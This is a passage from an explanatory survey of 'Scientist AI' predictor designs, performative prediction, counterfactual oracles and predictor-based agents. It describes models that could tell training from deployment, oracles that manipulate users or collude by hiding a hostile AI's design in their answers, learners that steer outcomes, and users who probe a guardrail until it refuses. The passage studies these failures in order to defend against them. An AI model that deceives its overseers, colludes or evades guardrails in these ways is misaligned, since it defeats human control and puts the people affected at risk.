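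where $y$ is the statement in question, $x$ is the context the user supplies, $D_n$ is the set of $n$ training records, and $P_0$ is the prior, the probabilities before any data. The prior covers *causal models*, which are programs that specify how each part of the world depends on others, and it favours short ones. Data shift weight towards the models that explain them best. In the simple case where exactly one model $W$ is right, the answer is a weighted average over all of them:

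$$P_n(y\mid x)=\sum_W P_n(W\mid x)\,P_n(y\mid x,W).$$

The designers' choice of prior and data determines this number. The training penalty reaches zero only when every answer equals the posterior, so a perfectly trained predictor cannot give a different answer that is more persuasive or convenient. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest, though it can still be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad.

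Several causal models may explain the data equally well. Fornasiere and colleagues respond that the predictor should average over them and has no drive to run an experiment to find out which is correct. If one theory gives a treatment a 90% chance of success, a rival theory gives it 10%, and the two have equal weight, the predictor's answer is 50%. Averaging is useful for safety because a hazard that appears in only one theory still raises the estimate of harm. The averaged answer is less useful to a doctor, and observational data may never distinguish the two theories.

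Another objection is that nobody can compute this average exactly for a world described in ordinary language. The predictor would be a neural network that approximates it, and Bengio and colleagues rely on more computing power to make the approximation more accurate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes this improvement as an advantage over current AI, in which more training has sometimes led to more deception.

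The mathematical support for convergence is weaker than it appears. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of the predictor's answers that are overconfident, for example above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, shrinks towards zero as training continues. But their proof assumes that the predictor converges on the posterior for nearly all the questions it will receive, and the result follows almost immediately from that assumption. The proof also allows errors to persist on rare questions, which a plan for a catastrophe is likely to raise.

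Bengio and colleagues' practical answer is to leave a margin for the predictor's error. If the error is at most two percentage points and users want to block anything with a risk above 5%, they can block anything the predictor rates above 3%. This requires knowing the size of the error, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring it to future work.

### Explanations and hidden knowledge

Some questions are too hard for a neural network to answer in one pass, so the design includes an *Explainer*, a second trained model that proposes latent statements relevant to the question. The predictor estimates how likely these statements are to be true, estimates the answer under different combinations of them, and averages the results.

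Suppose someone asks whether a cancer drug will pass its trial, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the drug reaches the tumour". The predictor gives this statement a 40% chance of being true. It gives the drug a 60% chance of passing if the statement is true and a 5% chance if it is false, so the overall chance of passing is $0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.05=0.27$. For a mathematical conjecture, the latent statement might be a sketch of a proof. The system can show users these statements along with the final number.

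Fornasiere and colleagues call the two parts a generator and an estimator. They argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, so the generator may produce misleading arguments as long as the estimator judges them fairly. This is right in exact probability theory, where averaging over any latent statement leaves the answer unchanged. But the choice of statements matters more when the predictor is approximate. A generator that repeatedly left out the same hazard could lower the estimated risk without proposing anything false.

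The Explainer is also used during training, where it must include "X is true" among its latent statements whenever a record reports that someone claimed X. This requirement is the main reply to the objection that factual phrasing might not carry over to informal subjects. Outside mathematics and measurement, nearly all the records are communication acts. A predictor might be trained on thousands of opinions about whether a company treats its staff fairly, but no factual record of it. It could then learn to treat "the company treats its staff fairly" as meaning that people say it does.

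Bengio and colleagues argue that training should favor the true reading because it explains the data more simply. One fact about the world can account for reports by many people in different languages, while a predictor without that fact must explain each report separately. This is plausible for events such as a bridge collapse, but less convincing where a popular mistake explains the reports just as well. Bengio and colleagues call the argument an assumption and propose tests for it, such as checking whether answers stay the same when the question is translated, and whether they change when "X is true" is replaced with "this source said X".

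Even if factual phrasing works, the predictor's answers might not reflect everything the network has learned. Researchers call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose a network has learned from sensor data that a valve in a factory is stuck, and also that inspectors will report that it works. When asked about the valve, the network might answer that it works, as the inspectors would. The true answer and the inspectors' answer are the same whenever the inspectors are right, so tests that rely on inspectors would not show which one the network has learned to give.

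Bengio and colleagues reply that users can ask about the valve itself rather than about the inspectors, and that the latent statements have to contribute to the prediction. A false conclusion would need a false probability somewhere in the chain, which training penalises. They concede that this covers only information the network can put into words. A planning process inside the network might usually give sensible explanations and distort only the answers that matter for safety. Finally, they argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that does this, because the process would have to make many errors that fit together. They therefore rely on their safety theorem for the unsolved part of the problem.

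### Keeping consequences out of training

*Consequence-invariance* is the requirement that training never depends on the effects of the predictor's answers. The penalty, the rule for adjusting the network and the choice of which saved version to release must not favour a predictor because of the effects its answers had or would have, or the desirable effects they might have.

For example, developers may train a flood forecaster on a fixed record of past floods, and may train it to predict whether a warning would lead people to leave their homes. They must not reward it for successful evacuations or keep the version whose warnings led to the most of them. They also must not choose the version whose forecasts proved most accurate after release, because some forecasts affect the events they predict. They can add what happened after a warning to the data for a later training run, but only as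 an ordinary record.

Bengio and colleagues rule out letting the results of deployment shape the selection of future predictors. Taken strictly, this requirement conflicts with normal product development, because companies routinely keep the versions their customers like and drop the rest. A company that did this would bring consequences back into training even if the training program itself didn't use them.

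The requirement also has a mathematical version. The past leaves some future events, such as fair coin tosses, completely open. If we swap heads and tails in all of them and relabel the questions to match, the predictor's answers should stay the same. A predictor that favoured futures with more heads would fail this test. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior passes. A half-trained predictor is bound to make lopsided errors, so during training they require only that the training process treat the swapped versions alike.

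The protection extends only to futures that the prior treats as interchangeable. In one example from Bengio and colleagues, the predictions influence a number that drifts up and down. The condition stops a predictor from steering the number towards any fixed target except zero, which is exempt because it is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues have not worked out how much protection the condition gives for realistic events, or exactly how it relates to the plain requirement that training contain no reward for consequences.

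### Deciding which answers to release

An honest predictor could still help someone do harm. LawZero's example is a user who asks whether a particular set of steps would yield 5 grams or more of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55%. Before showing this number to the user, the surrounding code, or *scaffold*, uses the predictor to estimate how likely a harmful event would be if the answer is released and if it is withheld. LawZero supposes that the probability is 30% if the answer is released, which it calls "clearly much too high", so the system returns "noprediction" instead of the number.

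LawZero gives no figure for the second probability, but the rule depends on it. The guardrail calculates

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of harm with the answer and $p_0$ the probability without it. It withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a chosen threshold. If $p_0$ is 1%, then $\Delta$ is 3.7, and almost any sensible threshold would block the answer. If the user is already dangerous and $p_0$ is 28%, then $\Delta$ is only 0.1. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would release the answer despite the 30% chance of harm, because the answer adds little to it. Designers who also want to limit the total risk would need another rule.

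A refusal can suggest to a user that a recipe is promising. If the system answers when a recipe is unlikely to work and refuses when it might work, the user can keep adjusting the recipe until the system refuses.

Small risks can also accumulate. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the system releases 100 related answers, each of which adds 0.09. If the effects add up, the probability of a harm rises from one in a million to nearly 1%, even though each answer stayed below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, for the whole deployment. They assume that the ideal posterior stays within this limit behind the guardrail, and say that anyone deploying a real system would have to establish how the individual risks combine.

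The rule also assumes that not answering is the safe choice. That is reasonable when someone asks for a toxin recipe but not when a doctor needs an answer during an emergency, a case that Bengio and colleagues say requires separate analysis. The rule requires people to specify which events count as harmful, too. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the whole alignment problem, but they think an imperfect one is good enough here because it affects only the guardrail, not the predictor's training.

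The same mechanism could check the actions of other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026), an outside paper on how to assure whole systems, gives the example of a predictor estimating what would happen if an agent installed a software patch it had proposed. The paper recommends combining such estimates with independent checks. This is sensible because one error in the predictor could otherwise affect every decision. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that a predictor used as a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

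### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

The safety theorem is about predictors that cause harm despite the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would increase the log-odds of the harmful event (the quantity in the formula above) by more than $A_{\text{safe}}$. They measure this increase using the ideal posterior, so a hazard does not count if the data contain no evidence of it.

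To compare like with like, they sort all possible predictors into bands according to their training penalty, or *loss*. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall, although they make different errors. The theorem uses two quantities:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
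- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band.

The theorem states that at every point in training,

$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The proof takes only a few lines. In any band $B$, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times the original share, and the original share is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall probability is the average of these shares across the bands:

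$$\sum_B P(\text{dangerous}\mid B)\,P(B)\le C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}\sum_B P(B)=C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Whether the theorem is reassuring depends entirely on the two numbers, which nobody has measured. The values below are invented.

| $R_{\text{shell}}$ | $C_{\text{bad}}$ | Bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor | What it tells developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 100 | 1 in 10 million | Danger is very unlikely |
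| 1 in a billion | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | Perhaps too high for a catastrophe |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 1 | Nothing |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | Nothing |

No probability exceeds 1, so the bound is empty once $C_{\text{bad}}$ reaches $1/R_{\text{shell}}$.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. In their example, serious harm would require a mental-health chatbot's guardrail to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If each error occurred independently in 1% of predictors, only one predictor in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000 errors. They stress that the 1% is invented and that the theorem does not assume independence.

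The example assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. A neural network uses the same internal features for many similar questions, so one flaw can cause thousands of matching errors. For example, a network that rates flattering replies as harmless might approve all 10,000 replies because of that flaw alone. The relevant share would then be the share of predictors with the flaw, which could be closer to 1 in 100.

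An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose there are a million questions, of which 100 matter for a particular harm. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, those 100 account on average for 0.01% of its squared length. If the harm requires them to account for 1%, the appendix's formula puts the chance below one in $10^{7{,}800}$. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions that many networks share and that barely affect the loss.

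Measuring $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be difficult too. Almost every untrained network is very inaccurate, but the bands that matter for a useful product contain accurate networks, so finding enough of them by random sampling would take far too long. Bengio and colleagues suggest that methods from statistical physics for sampling rare states might help. They also say that tests could show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is large, if researchers found many dangerous predictors in one band, but that tests alone could not show that it is small.

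The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small depends on consequence-invariance. If training contains no information about what a predictor's answers would cause, it does not directly favour dangerous predictors over harmless ones with the same loss. It might still favour them indirectly. If networks that contain a planning process reach a given accuracy sooner than other networks, training will produce more planners at that accuracy, and some may be dangerous. This is a new form of the hidden optimiser problem from the previous section. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an optimiser would still have to produce a rare pattern of errors. They propose testing whether signals available during training, such as the size of the adjustments to the network, correlate with whether a predictor is dangerous. A strong correlation would mean that $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be large.

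Bengio and colleagues treat a hostile AI's influence on the data as a separate problem. If the posterior gave high probability to such an AI having written some of the documents, it would also predict the harm that AI was likely to do, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. A predictor that hid the AI's influence would no longer match the posterior and would be among the predictors the theorem covers. This reply works only if the threat can be inferred from the data, and they exclude data that someone has deliberately selected to steer the results.

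Much of the safety case therefore lies outside the proofs:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior treats interchangeable futures alike | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$ | Proved, if a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists |
| Overconfident answers become rare | Proved, if training converges on the posterior |
| Training converges on the posterior | Assumed |
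| Factual phrasing keeps its meaning in every subject | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are small | Argued informally |
| The posterior behind its guardrail is safe over a whole deployment | Assumed |

Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler result that does not assume $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small. If training converges on the posterior, and the posterior is safe with its guardrail, then the trained predictor becomes safe in the limit. But no real predictor reaches the limit, so this result does not cover the imperfect predictors that developers would actually have, which the theorem assuming a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ was meant to cover.

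### What exists so far

The theorem concerns a single predictor and its hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues leave out deliberate misuse, ordinary mistakes, groups of predictors that interact, and the safety of agents that developers build around a predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues expect to restrict and regulate access to the system. They hope a public version would need only to require users to phrase their questions as factual statements and to bar them from asking how an agent, such as an expert chemist, would do something.

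No one appears to have published a trained Scientist AI or a benchmark result for one by early December 2026. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components.

In the one experimental paper on LawZero's research page, researchers tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model read a particular sentence, they switched off some of its internal activity or added random noise to it. The models could identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish the two disturbances. Because developers sometimes switch off activity during training and add noise during use, the researchers suggest that a model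 might be able to tell training from use. That would make tests of any model less trustworthy, but the experiment doesn't show whether a disinterested predictor can be built.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a book excerpt from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. The 2025 plan included fine-tuning an existing frontier model as a quick way to make one. The stronger safety argument requires a predictor trained from scratch on contextualized data. A fine-tuned guardrail could be useful, but it would start with whatever goals the original model had acquired, and the 2026 theorem would not cover it.

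## Predictions that change the events they predict

Even a predictor with no goals and no tools affects the world once people act on its answers. A recommendation system that predicts a viewer will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the viewer more likely to watch it. A traffic service that forecasts a clear road sends drivers there and fills it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give both examples and trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described, so theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy.

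Researchers call a prediction *performative* if it changes the probability of the event it predicts. This effect can make the prediction more accurate, so developers who reward accuracy might unintentionally reward the effect too. That is a concern for a predictor that is meant to have no stake in outcomes.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a respected forecaster announces the probability $q$ that depositors will rush to take their money out of a certain bank this month. If $q$ is at most 0.5, most depositors stay calm and the true chance of a run is 0.30. If $q$ is higher, many withdraw their money to be safe, and the true chance is 0.95. Writing $R(q)$ for the true chance after the announcement,

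$$R(q)=\begin{cases}0.30 & \text{if } q\le 0.5\\ 0.95 & \text{if } q>0.5.\end{cases}$$

A *fixed point* is a forecast that is still correct after everyone has heard it, so that $q=R(q)$. This example has two, 0.30 and 0.95. A forecast of 0.60 is not a fixed point, because announcing it raises the chance to 0.95.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used fixed points to answer Morgenstern. They showed that a self-consistent forecast always exists if $R$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a graph of outcome against forecast, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge has to meet the diagonal. The bank-run curve jumps at 0.5, so the theorem does not cover it. That curve still has two fixed points, but one with a different jump could have none. Suppose a forecast above 0.5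 made the central bank step in and cut the chance of a run from 0.70 to 0.20. The chance would then be 0.20 after any forecast above 0.5 and 0.70 after any other, so no forecast would be correct.

Where two fixed points exist, a score for accuracy can favour one of them. The expected squared error of an announcement is

$$(q-R(q))^2+R(q)\,(1-R(q)).$$

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the true chance, and the second how uncertain the event remains.

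| Announcement | True chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

Announcing 0.95 produces less than a quarter as much error as announcing 0.30, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. Even 0.60, which is wrong by 35 percentage points, scores better than 0.30, which is exactly right. The logarithmic penalty from the first section is also lower for 0.95 (0.20) than for 0.30 (0.61). If developers release several forecasters and keep the one with the best record, they will keep the one that announces 0.95. Among 100 such banks, that forecaster would cause about 65 more runs than one that announced 0.30.

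Ordinary retraining does not make this comparison. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded the field Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey, calls a model *stable* if no other model would do better on the data that its own release produces. It calls a model *optimal* if it has the lowest error after release. Both 0.30 and 0.95 are stable, but only 0.95 is optimal. If a developer starts with a forecast of 0.40 and keeps refitting it to the latest records, the records show runs at 30% of banks, so the forecast moves to 0.30 and stays there. If the developer starts at 0.60, the forecast moves to 0.95. The starting point alone determines which stable forecast the developer reaches, even though 0.95 has the lower error.

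Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex. For a single forecast scored by squared error, this means the true probability must always change by less than the forecast does. The bank example fails this condition by a wide margin because raising the forecast from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the chance of a run by 65 percentage points.

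Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a new model's error after release into its error on existing data, which *learning* reduces, and the change in error that the model causes by altering the data, which they call *steering*. Suppose the forecaster currently announces 0.30 and the developer is considering 0.95. On existing records, 0.95 has an expected error of 0.6325, three times that of 0.30. Releasing it changes the depositors' behaviour, which reduces the error by 0.585 to 0.0475. The developer will therefore reject 0.95 if they test on old records but choose it if they test on live results.

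### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

One remedy is to reward only the answers that nobody sees. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes this for a worst case, a superintelligent oracle that would manipulate its users into releasing it if this raised its reward. After the *counterfactual oracle* gives an answer, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone. When this happens, called an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. Otherwise the oracle receives no reward and is shut off before anyone reads the answer.

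The oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, so it cannot raise its reward by influencing readers. It does best by reporting what it expects to happen if its answer stays hidden. If the chance of a bank run without an announcement is 0.30, it will answer 0.30. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this in a causal diagram where the actual state of the world has no effect on the reward.

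A counterfactual oracle suits warnings well because it describes the danger as it would be without the warning. People who ask about future dangers usually hope to prevent them. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, they want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them.

But Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, since the person reading it knows that someone has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's own experiment shows how much this can matter. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was published, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. A self-consistent forecast,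 one that would still be correct after publication, would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

In the bank example, the gap could be dangerous. Suppose rumours are already spreading, so that the chance of a run is 0.60 if the forecaster publishes nothing. The counterfactual oracle, which has no incentive to cause a run, correctly answers 0.60. Depositors read this, and the chance rises to 0.95.

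Erasures also deprive users of some answers they wanted, and the oracle learns only from those cases. If the question is whether a treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when the answer is hidden, or there will be no result to score the answer against. In the design from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only inside the system's planning model. Users then lose no answers, but they depend on that model to correctly describe a world in which nobody reads the answer.

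Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This would prevent a long manipulative message, but the oracle could still choose between "0.30" and "0.95" if both were on the list. They warn against asking such an oracle questions where naming an unlikely outcome could make it likely.

### Several oracles at once

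The counterfactual design can fail when more than one oracle is in use. Suppose two oracles predict the chance of a run on the same bank, and each one's answers are erased at random, independently of the other's. When the first oracle's answer is erased, depositors still read the second's. If the second's answer is 0.95, the chance of a run is 0.95, and training moves the first toward that answer. The same happens to the second when its own answer is erased, so both can settle on 0.95 without any plan to. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned of a similar problem if users respond to an erasure by putting the same question to another oracle. Erasing all the answers at once would help, but everyone who runs such an oracle would have to coordinate.

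Armstrong later described deliberate collusion in *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. Each of two oracles could use the last digits of its answer to encode the design of a hostile AI that would give the other oracle the maximum reward. An erasure hides only one answer, so people might still build the AI described in the other. Encoding a design doesn't help the oracle that does it, but both gain if both do it. Armstrong added that whether oracles would do this depends on how they make decisions, what they gain and what precautions people take.

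A commenter on the post thought the oracles might not need to reason about cooperation, because if each simulates a world that contains the other, two hostile messages could each be a correct prediction given the other. The commenter suggested that each oracle should instead simulate a world in which its own algorithm returns nothing, and delete the output of any process there with the same logical structure as that algorithm. The commenter conceded that such a process might be hard to define formally.

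Deliberate collusion is a serious objection to the counterfactual oracle because Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that the oracle maximises reward. It is less of a threat with a predictor that was never rewarded in training for the consequences of its predictions. Accidental collusion, in which forecasters learn from each other's effects, can happen even if none of them is maximising reward.

### Treating the announcement as an intervention

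The Scientist AI plan lets people read the predictor's answers and requires the predictor to take the effects of those answers into account. Bengio and colleagues have it estimate the chance of a run *if* someone announces a given probability $q$, written $Q(\text{run}\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{announce } q))$. This question has one correct answer for each value of $q$, which is 0.30 when $q$ is 0.30, and 0.95 when $q$ is 0.60 or 0.95. Training therefore never requires the predictor to choose between fixed points.

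The term "do" means that someone sets the number from outside. If forecasters usually announce 0.95 only for banks in trouble, hearing 0.95 is evidence of trouble. Setting the number to 0.95 by hand is no evidence about the bank's accounts, although it can still frighten depositors. Bengio and colleagues therefore require such an intervention to change the predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past. Consequence-invariance also keeps the announcement's effects out of training, so a bank run that follows an announcement of 0.95 cannot reinforce the predictor's tendency to announce it.

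It is difficult to learn how different announcements would affect the outcome, because only the one actually made has an observable result. Heitzig lists estimating the effects of the others as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data, but it is uncertain how much a predictor could learn from these about a financial panic. Later training data would also have to record each announcement alongside what followed. Otherwise, the next predictor could treat bank runs caused by a forecast as evidence that the banks were weak.

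### Letting audited code choose

Even with perfect estimates, someone has to decide which number to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave this to the scaffold, the ordinary code around the predictor. It looks for values of $q$ that satisfy

$$q=Q(\text{run}\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{announce } q))$$

and chooses between them by written rules that outsiders can audit. One acceptable rule is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted harm, which here means 0.30. The guardrail would probably give the same result. If the chance of a run is 0.30 without an announcement, announcing 0.95 raises the log-odds by 3.8, enough to exceed almost any sensible threshold.

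If no fixed point exists, the scaffold can choose the forecast closest to the true chance that results from publishing it. In the central bank example, this forecast is 0.50. Publishing it makes the true chance 0.70, so the forecast is 20 percentage points too low.

The choice between fixed points can give a system a great deal of control. In Bengio and colleagues' example of a drifting number, the number goes up with whatever probability the predictor announces, as long as this is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is therefore self-fulfilling. A system free to choose among these forecasts could announce 75% whenever the number was below some target and 25% whenever it was above. It would steer the number to the target without ever making an inaccurate forecast, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the steering.

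Audited rules make this control visible but do not remove it. If a rule selects the 0.30 forecast because it avoids a bank run, the system as a whole is steering depositors, even though the predictor is not. Few people would object to that, but elections are a harder case. Simon studied forecasts that draw voters towards the expected winner. If that effect is strong enough, two forecasts that name different winners could each be self-consistent. People would disagree about which result was less harmful, and whoever wrote the rule would influence the election.

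### Answering with a set

Heitzig reasons that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do, so he tries to keep that influence while removing the oracle's choice of what to report. A general rule would determine the set of probabilities the oracle reports.

An obvious rule is that the true chance, once people have heard the set, must lie within it. This is too weak. In the bank example, the set containing only 0.30 passes and so does the set containing only 0.95, so the oracle would still have to choose. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 always passes but is useless. Heitzig's stronger condition is

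$$C=\{f(C') : C'\subseteq C\},$$

where $f(C')$ is the true chance if people act on $C'$, and the empty set stands for no answer. The reported set $C$ has to contain every chance that could result from people acting on some part of it, and nothing else. The oracle reports the smallest such set, which always exists by a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski.

In simple cases, one can find this set by starting with the chance of the event when nothing is announced, then repeatedly adding the chance that would result from announcing the set so far, until nothing new appears. If the chance of a run is 0.30 without an announcement, the set is just 0.30, because announcing 0.30 leaves the chance unchanged. If rumours have already raised the chance to 0.60, the first entry is 0.60. Announcing 0.60 raises the chance to 0.95, so the set becomes 0.60 and 0.95. If depositors who hear both numbers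 react as they would to the higher one, announcing both adds nothing new and the set is complete. This set includes the chance of a run after it is published, which the counterfactual oracle's answer of 0.60 does not.

Heitzig proves that, for many questions, the smallest interval runs from the event's chance if no answer is given to the fixed point that repeated announcements would reach. The proof requires that the reaction be continuous and never fall as the forecast rises, and that the reaction to an announced range stay within the range of reactions to its individual values. The proof does not cover the bank example, because the reaction there jumps at 0.5.

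The smallest set can leave out important possibilities, as when it contains only 0.30 and so doesn't show that a panic could sustain itself. Heitzig therefore offers an even-handed version that includes every fixed point, but this makes the answer wider and less useful. In one of Heitzig's examples, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. The chance is 40% if she gets no answer, and the fixed points are 10%, 80% and 90%. The smallest set covers 10% to about 26%, plus some scattered higher values, while the even-handed set covers everything from 10% to 90%.

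Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions "a real modelling decision", so designers keep some discretion. But they choose once, before they know the questions, which makes it much harder to favour a particular outcome than if the system could choose each answer separately.

### Evidence that learners exploit the feedback

A learning algorithm that has an incentive to steer events may not learn to do so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in small simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in an algorithm's data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour.

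In the simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. This guess adds at least 0.25 to the squared error now but reduces the error later. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a network a little after each error, almost never guessed this way.

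Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The measure of success was the same, but the models now often made the bad guess on purpose-built tests like this one. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made this more common. A company selects models in a similar way when it keeps whichever forecaster has the best record after release.

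Steering also arose without selection between models. In another test, cooperating reduced a model's immediate reward but increased its reward on the next turn. Krueger and colleagues set a simple reinforcement learner to consider only its immediate reward, so it should not have cooperated. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, it credited the reward from earlier cooperation to cooperating now. Learning from live results can therefore reward steering even when the designers have set the algorithm to ignore the future.

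The third simulation modeled a news service. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Some change was built into the simulation. Population-based training increased it only in recommenders already more than 60% accurate, which suggests a model has to be fairly capable before it can exploit its influence on users.

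Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves models between copies of the environment so that when one model steers its environment, another model benefits. It worked well in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

The models were very small and their environments were designed to reward steering, so the results show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is in large systems. The 2026 experiments on OpenAI's o3 make the failure more plausible in large models, because later checkpoints followed their grader more closely. These experiments did not test whether a model would change the events it was predicting.

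Making a predictor myopic would not be enough either. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a myopic predictor as one that chooses each prediction only for its own outcome. This removes the incentive in Krueger and colleagues' tests, where the benefit comes at a later step. But in the bank example, announcing 0.95 improves the score of that same announcement, so a myopic forecaster could still favour it.

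### Whether influence makes a predictor an agent

Two forecasters might each announce a 0.95 probability that a bank will fail, and so each cause a run on it. One learned from a fixed record in which similar banks had usually failed. Developers chose the other because forecasters like it had the best scores after release.

If depositors are steadier, so that a low forecast makes the chance of a run 0.02 instead of 0.30, the calm fixed point has an expected squared error of 0.0196, lower than the 0.0475 for announcing 0.95. Selection on live scores would then switch to the calm forecast. Such selection favours whichever outcome is easier to predict, which is a weak form of goal-directedness even if no forecaster represents the goal internally. The forecaster trained on the fixed record would keep announcing 0.95, because its data don't include the new reaction.

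The forecaster trained on a fixed record is still a hazard, and people may need to check its answers or withhold them, but its training did not select for the influence it has. If the government insured all deposits and high forecasts stopped causing runs, this forecaster would be wrong until someone updated its data. If developers instead kept selecting forecasters by their scores on live forecasts, they would favour any new forecast that made depositors predictable again, including ones that nobody had thought to guard against.

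## How a predictor is turned into an agent

A predictor with no goals can still supply forecasts to a system that pursues a goal. Developers only have to add code that picks actions by their predicted results, carries them out and feeds the actual results back to the predictor.

### Scoring actions in a loop

Suppose a theatre manager wants Saturday's performance to sell out. A short program could use a general predictor to work towards that goal:

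```
repeat until the goal is reached or time runs out:
    for each action in the list:
        score = predict(goal, do(action), history)
    result = execute(the action with the highest score)
    add the action and its result to history
```

At each step $t$ the program takes the action

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a} P(G\mid \mathrm{do}(a),h_t),$$

where $G$ is the goal and $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far. This is nearly the program that Karnofsky wrote down for Tallinn in 2011, with `execute` in place of `report` and a loop around it.

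Here is how it might run, with invented probabilities of a sell-out:

| Action | Wednesday | Thursday, after one price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the ticket price | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Email past customers | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Put up posters | 0.44 | 0.30 |

On Wednesday the program cuts the price. Only a few more tickets sell overnight, which suggests weak demand, so all three probabilities fall. Emailing past customers now has the highest score, and on Thursday the program sends the email.

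The predictor has only given its best predictions in response to six questions, and it has not been trained further. Yet the whole system keeps working towards a sell-out after a disappointing first attempt. If a rival theatre cut its prices too, the scores would change and the program might switch to a different action. This behaviour is what makes agents worrying, and it comes from a few lines of code.

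A short description of such a program leaves out some hard work. Someone has to supply the list of actions. The program also has to look ahead, because the value of a price cut on Wednesday, for example, depends on what the program does on Thursday and Friday. It could score whole sequences of actions, but ten possible actions at each of ten steps make ten billion sequences. If it scores one action at a time instead, the predictor has to forecast what the program will do later.

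Choosing the highest score also tends to select actions that the predictor has overrated. Suppose 1,000 actions each have a true 30% chance of success, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 46%, and the program will choose that action because of the error in its estimate. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the critic argued that something equivalent to a persistent goal could come from any mismatch between a system's model of the world and reality, even if the system had no hidden goal. For example, a predictor with a consistent error, such as always overrating posters, would make the theatre program put up posters again and again, as if that were its goal.

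### Why the program needs "do"

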